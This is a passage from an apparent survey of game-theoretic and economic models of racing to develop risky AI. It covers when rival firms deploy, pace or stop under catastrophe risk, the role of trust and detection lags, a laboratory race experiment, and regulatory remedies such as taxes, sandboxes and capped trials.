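which does not depend on D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player with no rival would also consider not deploying, so it would deploy only if the leader's payoff were positive, which requires V to be above (I + qD)/((1 − S)(1 − q)). When V is between these two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", rivals deploy even though the leader expects to lose. A planner would wait for a still higher V, because it counts the damage to both players. The table shows all three thresholds when I = 1, q = 0.2 and the follower gets nothing.

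| Damage to each player, D | Rivals deploy above | A player with no rival deploys above | Planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Suppose the technology is worth 3. If D is 10, the leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower 2. If D is 100, the leader expects to lose 18.6 and the follower 20. The advantage of leading is 1.4 in both cases. Raising D widens the range of values at which rivals deploy at an expected loss, but does not bring deployment forward.

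Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives if its rival also refrains, so waiting has a payoff of about zero, and the expected loss from nuclear war reduces only the payoff from striking. The threshold for a first strike then rises with D, as it does for a player with no rival. Tan argues that waiting is not safe in this way in the AGI race, because the rival will deploy.

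Although the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when rivals deploy, its probability does, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, rivals in the example deploy only when the technology is worth more than 2.5, twice as much as before. This weakens Tan's prediction about "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity's existence. Tan expects them to have no decisive effect on the race unless they lead to rules that change the players' payoffs, such as liability for unsafe deployment or sharing of the prize. That follows if a warning shot only convinces players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. If it also convinces them that a catastrophe is more likely, they will wait for a larger prize even in Tan's model.

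The size of the catastrophe also matters when players think some developers are safer than others. Suppose a player puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.20 if it deploys and 0.25 if its rival does. With D = 10, leading has an extra benefit of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the player deploys at a value of 0.63 instead of 1.25. A larger D increases this benefit, so the player deploys sooner. Tan calls the benefit the "saviour premium" and connects it with the unilateralist's curse, since each of several rivals may believe it is the safest.

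The same formula applies when the player thinks its own deployment is riskier than its rival's, a case Tan does not discuss. If the player puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.25 for itself and 0.20 for its rival, it deploys only at values above 2.0, and a larger D raises that threshold. The loss cancels exactly only if the probability of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys.

Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model of an AGI race, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium when the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first, much as it did in the one-move race with D = 6. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, whereas players already in a race take the rival's acceleration for granted. Tan's conclusion depends on that last assumption, which is the third premise.

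### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race in which rivals can slow down and respond to each other throughout. They refer to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. They ask when firms interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention.

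Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Disaster cannot happen while neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, disaster has a positive hazard rate, which may increase with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause while capability is above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

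A firm's profits grow at a rate of α times its own speed of development minus β times its rival's speed, where β is smaller than α. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and the threshold moves at speed g = 0.5. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both advance at the threshold's speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, but the firms face no risk.

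The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, changing hazard. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions of Markov perfect equilibria, separated by two cut-offs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and no permanent pacing by firms that start level at the threshold | The extra growth from racing is worth more to the firms than the risk costs them |
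| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing | Pacing together is better for both, but slowing down does not pay if the rival always races |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | A leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if the rival always races |

In the lowest region, both firms earn more by racing, so their interests don't conflict. Society may still lose, because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted some of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain, and they would race in fewer cases. In this model, a larger catastrophe can deter a race if the firms bear or care about enough of the loss.

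### When racing and pacing are both equilibria

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cut-offs. If both firms start level at the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give each firm a payoff of 0.40 times its initial rate of profit from pacing and 0.34 times from racing. Racing has a 33% chance of ending in disaster within half a unit of time and an 80% chance within one. A unit of time is long here, since the firms discount a payoff one unit away by 95%. Pacing carries no risk, but both pacing and racing are equilibria.

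Suppose one firm has a small lead. Its capability is 0.20, at the threshold, and its rival's is 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on what the rival does next.

| Leader's choice | Rival's behaviour | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, then pace together | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |
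| Race | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slow down, then resume racing | Always races | 0.3396 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the last two figures, and the first follows from their formulas. A leader that slows down gains a short period without risk but gives up its lead. If the rival keeps racing, the leader is slightly worse off than if it had not slowed down, so racing remains an equilibrium.

With these payoffs, the leader risks little by attempting pacing. It loses 0.0052 if its rival does not follow and gains 0.0251 if the rival does, so it should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh do not make this calculation, because in their equilibria each firm knows the other's strategy. A leader facing a higher growth rate or a lower hazard would need to be more confident that its rival will follow.

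Pacing is also harder to begin when the firms are already well beyond the safety threshold, because they would have to wait a long time for the threshold to catch up, without any growth and while still at risk. If they are far enough beyond it, firms following the pacing strategy keep racing. The reasoning resembles the fatalism in Liski and Salanié's model.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on past behaviour. If the hazard rate never exceeds the upper cut-off, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race for ever after any departure from it. But the threat works only if both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing, which requires the hazard rate to be at or above the same lower cut-off as before. Unlike in some of the bandit games, such threats do not let the players cooperate in more cases. When the hazard rate is below the lower cut-off and the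 firms discount the future enough, racing is still the only outcome in subgame perfect equilibrium.

### Safety progress, patience and hidden models

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, and so more attractive, because the threshold follows the firms more closely. But it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that the second effect outweighs the first, so faster progress favours pacing overall. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.45, but it also lowers the cut-offs to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing remains an equilibrium, but permanent racing no longer is. However, if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

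More patient firms are also more willing to pace. In the example, the hazard rises as the race goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages. If the firms' discount rate rose from 3 to 8, the effective hazard would fall from 0.9 to about 0.41, and permanent pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. This agrees with the earlier result that patience favours abstaining when damage is permanent. Patience makes no difference if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, and it does not affect the cancellation in Tan's argument.

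So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's capability immediately. In practice, an AI company may have a more capable model in its laboratory than any it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new capability becomes visible, earns profit and creates risk only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead.

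The lag matters only when the effective hazard is between the two cut-offs, because pacing is never possible below them and always possible above them. Between them, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough, provided that the hazard rate always stays below the upper cut-off. The earlier example breaks this condition because its hazard rises without limit. If the hazard is instead constant whenever a firm is above the threshold, the formulas give the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

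| Constant hazard | Longest lag | Lead that a firm could build in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Pacing is therefore most fragile when the danger is barely large enough to make it worthwhile, because even a brief period of secrecy then makes cheating profitable. Joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the detection lag. These results concern Nash equilibria, not subgame perfect ones. *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by the same two economists, studies races in which a firm that stops cannot start again and its rival may be slow to notice that it has stopped.

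### Can a pause change anything?

The two models lead to different conclusions mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what happens when one player pauses. In Tan's model, the rival deploys at once and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause lowers the risk until the rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too.

Changing only this assumption in Tan's model changes the result. Suppose again that the technology is worth 3, costs 1 to deploy, and has a 0.20 probability of causing a catastrophe if a player deploys it now. But waiting lowers this probability by a quarter, to 0.15, perhaps because the rival needs time to catch up and does more safety research meanwhile. Deploying is then worth 1.4 − 0.20D, and waiting is worth −0.15D. The player deploys only if D is less than 28, so a large enough catastrophe deters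 the player even though the rival still wins.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in much the same position as Tan's when a pause has no effect on the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the more capable firm, so if two firms are level and one will race regardless, the other gives up profit by pausing without reducing the danger. Tan's argument therefore fits best at the end of a race, when two rivals both have a finished product and the first to deploy takes everything. It fits less well when one firm is clearly ahead, or when both still have years of development left. Tan similarly suggests that a leader that can verify its rival is far behind will put safety first. But a follower that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

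In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the premises behind this kind of race. They say that advocates of racing see the choice facing two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, with racing as defection. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. If it could not, Tan's S would be well above zero, and the advantage of leading would be smaller.

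They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible. They argue, more from judgement than from mathematics, that a country can influence whether its opponent races, through cooperation or deterrence, and that its own racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Much therefore depends on what each side believes about the other, because a government that assumes its rival will race may help cause the rival to do so.

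### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race between two companies. Participants recruited online played in pairs and saw each other's past choices. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

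A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen it, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Losers faced no risk, so unlike in Tan's model, the winner's unsafe choices could harm only the winner.

In a race of the expected length of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. A higher maximum risk should therefore have given pairs a strong reason to avoid racing.

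| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would choose more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but found no significant difference. They added the 10% version later. When they compared participants' averages, players made significantly more unsafe choices in the 10% version than in the other two, but the differences were not significant in their regressions. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice among gambles, did not predict how they behaved.

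This is only weak evidence that people ignore the size of a danger. Players faced the maximum risk only if they never chose safe development. Against a rival who always chose safely, a player could win the race with one unsafe choice in nine rounds, at a risk of 10% even in the most dangerous version. That player could expect 99 points instead of 59.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. In a regression on 2,888 choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

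The evidence is less secure for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, each step behind the rival was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an unsafe choice. The estimate was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). After rounds in which only the player had made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to make another unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

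The experiment included no shared loss, so it cannot show whether players would have treated one as cancelling out. But players tended to answer a rival's unsafe choices with unsafe ones and to choose more safely after safe ones. This fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals may respond to restraint than with Tan's assumption that they will go ahead regardless. However, the players saw every choice their rival made, whereas a real company that slows down may have to wait much longer to find out whether anybody has followed.

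## Stopping when rivals may not see it or may not follow

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on a panel at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would all prefer to stop together might not do so.

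In this model, two firms know how dangerous the technology is at every level of development, but each may not know whether its rival has stopped or ever would. Both advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and never falls as that technology advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

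The danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built. This fits a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses the kind of unknown limit discussed earlier.

### When each firm sees the other stop

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm at level x whose rival is at level y gets a share e^x/(e^x + e^y) of a prize proportional to e^(0.3x). The hazard rate at level t is 0.2e^(0.4t). A firm considering another small step compares the growth rate of its profit with the hazard rate. Both apply to everything it would earn from then on, so its patience doesn't affect the comparison.

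When the firms are at the same level, a step forward raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the larger prize and 0.5 from taking some of the rival's share. The hazard rate reaches 0.8 at a level of 3.47. A firm would advance to that level if it always assumed its rival would stay at its current level, even though the rival is keeping up.

A monopolist (here, a firm whose rival never left the starting point) would stop much sooner, at a level of 1.91, where it already has 87% of the prize. A further step would raise its profit at a rate of only 0.43, which equals the hazard rate at that level.

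Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every subgame perfect equilibrium, the final level of the leading technology lies between these two values. That level cannot be below 1.91 because the last firm to stop has a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, so it has at least as much to gain from another step as the monopolist does.

The proof of the upper limit uses backward induction. If one firm has already stopped when the other reaches 3.47, the other has no reason to go further and stops too. Suppose instead that both are still active at 3.47. If A stops, B sees this and stops too, so A can end the danger on its own. If A continues, the best outcome for it is that B stays where it is, and even then A would do better to stop. So neither firm goes past 3.47. The argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and follow.

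The limit is still dangerous. The next table applies their formulas to this example with a discount rate of 0.1. Values are multiples of a firm's initial profit per period.

| Both firms stop at | Chance of disaster by then | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1.01 | 22% | 10.5 |
| 1.91 | 44% | 10.1 |
| 3.47 | 78% | 7.3 |

The firms would do best to stop together at 1.01, where the growth of the prize equals the hazard rate. But if A stops there, B continues alone to 2.34 and takes most of the prize, leaving A with only 3.8. Stopping first is worth less than 7.3 at every level below 3.47, so by Fudenberg and Koh's condition, both firms go to 3.47 in every equilibrium, although each would be better off if neither had advanced at all. If a small lead wins a much larger share than it does here, the firms may stop at different levels, both below the upper limit.

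### When a stop goes unnoticed for a while

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. To separate the effect of the lag from everything else, they use an example in which the firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Profit grows at a rate of α = 0.5 times a firm's own speed minus β = 0.25 times its rival's, and the discount rate r is 0.1. The hazard rate λ is 1 at every level, which is more than the 0.5 that a firm could gain by advancing alone. (These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that r exceed α − β, but values remain finite and the formulas still work.)

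The table compares a firm's options in multiples of its current profit. Each firm gets 1.18 if both race forever and 10 if both stop now.

| Average lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second | Chance of disaster before the second firm notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 2.11 | 97% |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 | 94% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.75 | 83% |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 9% |

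A firm that stops first loses profit to its rival until the rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average lag is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 in the example, stopping first is worth less than racing. Racing for ever is then self-enforcing, because neither firm gains by stopping while the other continues, and disaster is certain. It is not the only equilibrium, since two firms that expect each other to stop immediately will still do so.

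The critical lag is longer when the hazard rate is higher, because racing is then worth less. It is also longer when the firms are more patient, because they care more about the safe profits that follow a joint stop. With a discount rate of 0.2, the critical lag would be 7.5.

When the average lag is below 15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless a disaster happens first. Disaster can still be likely at such lags. With an average lag of 5, a firm that stops faces an 83% chance of disaster before its rival notices. It still gains by stopping, because racing for ever makes disaster certain.

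Each firm would also rather stop second, because the firm that continues longer ends up ahead. Both may therefore continue past the point where they would like to stop together, each hoping the other will stop first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

Firms hold out for less time when news travels faster, because they gain less by stopping second. In the example, that gain falls from 0.63 to 0.07 when the average lag falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss from waiting does not fall. While both firms continue, each loses value at a rate of about 7.5 per unit of time, compared with the 10 that it would get from stopping together. Because the gain is about a tenth as large, a firm will hold out only about a tenth as long.

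Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the upper limit is at most proportional to the average lag. In the example, their general guarantee covers only average lags below about 0.05, but a direct calculation shows that the firms eventually stop racing with any average lag below 15.

### When a rival may never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would not stop even if it saw the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either willing to stop when stopping is in its interest or reckless, meaning that it never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop in this sense.

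In the same example with an average lag of 2, consider a firm that expects a willing rival to stop now. If the rival does, the firm gets 10 by stopping too, and 5.45 by continuing until it has confirmation. If the rival is reckless, the firm gets 0.74 by stopping and 1.18 by racing. Stopping is at least as good as waiting when

trust × 4.55 ≥ (1 − trust) × 0.44,

so trust must be at least 0.087.

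Stopping first requires more trust, because even a willing rival will continue until it notices that the firm has stopped. The firm then gets 3.24 if the rival is willing, 2.07 more than from racing, and still loses 0.44 if the rival is reckless. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if trust is at least 0.174. The two thresholds divide the levels of trust into three regions.

| Trust | What can happen in equilibrium |
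|---|---|
| Below 0.087 | Both firms race for ever, and disaster is certain |
| 0.087 to 0.174 | Willing firms may stop at once, but may also race for ever |
| Above 0.174 | Willing firms may stop at once, and there is a limit on how likely they are to race for ever |

In the top region, the limit falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing. When trust is one half, the chance that two willing firms both race forever is at most 4% in any equilibrium. If either firm is reckless, disaster is still certain.

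The thresholds seem low, since a firm may stop even when it thinks its rival is 90% likely to be reckless. They are low mostly because the hazard rate is high. If the rival never stops, a disaster will probably come soon whatever the firm does, so the firm gives up little by stopping. With a hazard rate of 0.55 instead of 1, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium unless trust is at least 0.44. Firms therefore need more trust in each other when the technology is less dangerous, even though racing for ever would still end in disaster.

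### How faster news can hurt

With full trust, faster news only helps in this model. When firms doubt each other, it makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will respond sooner. But it also makes waiting for confirmation more attractive, because a firm that waits will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

The table shows how the two effects change the outcome for firms with a trust of 0.083.

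| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at a trust of 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.301 | Willing firms may stop together or race |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.174 | Both always race |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.111 | Both always race |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.079 | One may stop first and the other follow |

Cooperation is possible when the average news lag is 4, because confirmation takes too long to be worth waiting for. At a lag of 2, waiting is worthwhile, but a rival would still respond too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile, so nobody stops. At 0.5, the rival would respond quickly enough to make cooperation possible again.

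In the example, this problem arises only when trust is between about 0.07 and 0.12. With a hazard rate of 0.55, the band is just as narrow, from about 0.53 to 0.57. When trust is above the band, faster news moves the firms directly into the region where stopping first is worthwhile. The middle of the table is therefore a reason for caution about partial improvements in monitoring between firms that barely trust each other, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

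Two willing firms can still race for ever in the top region. In the last row, where trust is only just above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's limit allows up to an 89% chance of this. If trust is below 0.047, even instant detection can't justify stopping first, because the rival is too unlikely to be willing to respond.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

So far, both firms have started from the same position and known it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning each other's capabilities makes rivals race less intensely if they are far apart, but more intensely if they are close.

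A change to the one-move race between a careful and a hasty developer shows how either effect can be larger. The prize is still 1, a hasty winner still causes a disaster with probability 0.1, and a disaster still does damage D to each developer. But the two developers are now level only half the time. The other half of the time, one of them is so far ahead that it wins no matter how hasty its rival is, and each is equally likely to be the one ahead.

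| Damage D | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the gap | Chance of disaster if both know it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0% or 10% | 5% |

When D is 2, both developers are hasty if they don't know the gap between them, because each may need the extra speed. If they learn the gap, they are hasty only when they are level, which halves the risk.

When D is 3, a developer who does not know the gap and expects a careful rival gets 0.50 by being careful and 0.45 by being hasty, because haste is often wasted when the developer is already ahead or cannot catch up. Both being careful is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both being hasty. If the developers learn that they are level, they know haste will decide the race, and both choose it. Openness then raises the risk from 0% to 5% if both would otherwise have been careful, but lowers it from 10% to 5% if both would have been hasty.

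Emery-Xu and colleagues judge openness to be better in the average race, though not necessarily in every race. A government that knows its rival is close behind might reasonably worry about publishing that fact. It has less reason to hide a decision to stop, because a rival can respond to the decision only if it knows about it.

When firms have agreed to hold back, transparency about capabilities also helps by preventing secret leads, as in the pacing race. Without such an agreement, transparency can make competitors more or less cautious, depending on how close their capabilities turn out to be.

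### What if firms can start again?

Fudenberg and Koh treat stopping as final because a firm that abandons development may lose its teams and infrastructure, and rebuilding them could cost too much. This assumption is plausible for a company that closes a research programme, but much less so for one that keeps its staff and equipment and merely postpones its next model. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work.

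In the example with a hazard rate of 1, two firms that have stopped at that level would have no reason to start again, even if they were free to. A firm that restarted would raise its profit at a rate of only 0.5 while facing a hazard rate of 1, even if its rival never responded.

But a firm that stops first loses much more if it can't resume. If the rival is reckless, a firm that stops for good loses 37% of the value of racing, while one that could pause for 0.1 units of time and then resume would lose only 5%. With an average lag of 0.1, a willing rival has a 63% chance of noticing the pause before it ends. A firm might therefore lose little by using a short pause to find out whether its rival would follow.

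A temporary pause would also be a weaker signal. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot resume, so a rival that learns of the stop knows it is still in effect. A rival that hears about a temporary pause can't be sure it hasn't already ended, and so has less reason to stop in response. The 5% is only the loss from trying, and does not show that the attempt would succeed.

Being able to restart could also help firms stop earlier. In the prize example, firms could not hold at 1.01 because a firm that had stopped could do nothing when its rival continued. If it could resume at once, its rival would gain no lead by continuing and might prefer to stay at 1.01 as well. Fudenberg and Koh study a model of pacing in which firms can pause and resume at will. They find that, for more general profit functions, the threat of racing later can give firms a reason to hold back now, a threat that firms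 cannot make if stops are final.

### When stopping does not end the danger

The results in *Racing to Ruin* depend at least as much on the assumption that the danger disappears when both firms stop. An existing AI system might remain dangerous for as long as people use it. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the hazard rate stays forever at the highest level it has reached.

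A firm that stops then avoids only further increases in the danger. Instead of comparing the growth rate of its profit with the hazard rate λ, it compares it with

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard rate rises as the technology advances. If the hazard rate is constant, this is zero, so the firm has no reason to stop however dangerous the technology is. For a given λ′, a higher hazard rate makes the firm less cautious, because it has a shorter future left to protect. This is close to the fatalism in Liski and Salanié's model. Patience also matters again, since a firm with a lower discount rate gives more weight to a lasting increase in danger.

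In the prize example, the hazard rate grows by 40% per unit of time, compounded continuously, and the new expression never exceeds 0.4. Profit grows at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, so lasting danger removes the upper limit of 3.47. If the hazard rate grew at 100% instead, lasting danger would lower the upper limit from 1.39 to 0.69.

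## Rules and agreements that correct over-use and delay

Players who cannot limit their own use of a risky technology may accept a rule that limits everyone's. But a rule strict enough to prevent over-use can also block tests that a planner would want, so the choice of rule depends on whether people are over-using the technology or delaying too long. In Pitsuwan's game of successive generations, the same reform can correct one error and worsen the other.

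### Who should decide?

Only the young choose in that game, and they ignore the damage an accident does to the old. One remedy is to give the old a say. Pitsuwan supposes that each decision maximizes a weighted sum of the two living generations' payoffs, with weight π on the young and 1 − π on the old. He interprets π as the young's share of political power. The benefit goes only to the young, so it is weighted by π, while an accident hurts both generations, so its damage has full weight. The earlier formulas for the equilibrium range still hold if πs replaces s and πδ replaces δ.

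| Case | The young decide alone | Equal power | Planner's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage lasts one period, δ = 0.5 | 0.32 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Damage lasts one period, δ = 0.9 | 0.28 to 0.73 | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Damage lasts for ever, δ = 0.9 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.10 |

When the damage is temporary, equal power between the young and the old always leads to under-use. Together, the two living generations count all the damage an accident would do now, but they ignore what later generations would learn from the test. When the young decide alone, their disregard for the old partly offsets this neglect.

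Pitsuwan shows that the optimum is an equilibrium if the young's share of power is

(δλ + 1 − δ)/(δs + 2(1 − δ)),

or 0.68 in the running example at δ = 0.5. Generations with that share can still settle on any cut-off between 0.23 and 0.33, so the reform makes the optimum possible but does not guarantee it. By the same formulas, any share from 0.58 to 0.82 keeps the planner's cut-off of 0.27 within the range.

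At δ = 0.9, every equilibrium under-uses the technology if the old have more than about 12% of the power. Above δ = 0.961, every equilibrium under-uses it even when the young decide alone. No division of power corrects this, because giving the old more power only lowers the cut-offs.

Pitsuwan proves these results only for temporary damage. The table's figures for permanent damage under equal power come from adding up the two generations' payoffs in the same way. When damage is permanent, equal power still leads to over-use, because neither generation counts damage after its own death. The young's share of power would have to fall to about a third for the planner's cut-off to be an equilibrium. A committee of people who share a technology's risks but not its profits is therefore likely to be too cautious about recoverable accidents, and may still not be cautious enough about accidents that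 do permanent damage.

### A tax that can turn into a subsidy

The standard remedy for harm to bystanders is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes the harm for its cost to others. In Pitsuwan's game with temporary damage, the tax would equal the old generation's expected damage, pλ. If the revenue does not go to the old, the young then face the same payoffs as under equal power. At δ = 0.5, they use cut-offs between 0.18 and 0.23, below the planner's 0.27, because the tax charges them for the damage but does not reward them for the information they produce.

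A fixed fee per use can allow for both. If the government sets the fee so that the young's short-run cut-off equals the planner's, the fee is 0.064 at δ = 0.5. This is less than half of the old generation's expected damage at a belief of 0.27, which is 0.136. At δ = 0.9, the fee becomes a subsidy of 0.09. If the damage is permanent, the young should again pay a fee, of about 0.10, or half the technology's benefit.

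Pitsuwan leaves such taxes to future research, but these amounts follow from his formulas. The subsidy at δ = 0.9 assumes that people play the short-run cut-off. If they already pre-empt each other, the subsidy may cause over-use. A government would therefore need to know both how people behave and how patient it should be.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman study taxes in an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. A disaster may reveal that the new technology has harmful uses, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. People become more optimistic with each year without a disaster.

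The planner switches a sector to the technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being locked in. Sectors where the technology could do little damage go first, and the others follow as a disaster seems less likely. In one numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever occur is 20%, half of the sectors that have adopted could not switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

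Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this equals the chance of a disaster now, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value of all the future damage that the firm ignores. In one sector of the example, the yearly damage would be four times output, and the firm would bear half of it. With growth of 2.6%, the tax starts at 71% of the sector's output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. With growth of 3.8%, it starts at five times output, which is effectively a ban.

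A tax at the same rate for every sector usually falls short of the optimum. It delays adoption in every sector, but the firms that would bear the least damage still adopt first, and society may suffer most from adoption in their sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax can work only if the sectors that are most dangerous for society are also the most dangerous for the firms in them.

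Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some such policy is always better than no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage, and that combining it with a uniform tax is better still. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not how much damage each firm would bear.

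In this model, knowledge arrives over time regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology, so keeping a sector out reduces output without slowing learning. In the running example, people learn only from use, so a ban on all use until the technology looked safer would never end. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might teach people something, and leave this to future work.

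### When developers and regulators disagree

A tax may also fail because the developer does not believe in the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator about the harm to society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

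Suppose the regulator expects harm of 10 per user and the developer expects 2. If the developer has to pay for the harm that actually occurs, it expects to pay only 2 per user, so it will release algorithms that the regulator thinks do more harm than good. A tax set in advance at the regulator's estimate solves this for the final release. But an optimistic developer will still want to run too large a trial, because it overestimates the chance that the results will justify a full release. To correct this, the regulator would need to know how optimistic each developer is, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

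Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids the problem. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, the regulator caps the size of the developer's trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. Every developer runs the largest trial the rule allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe.

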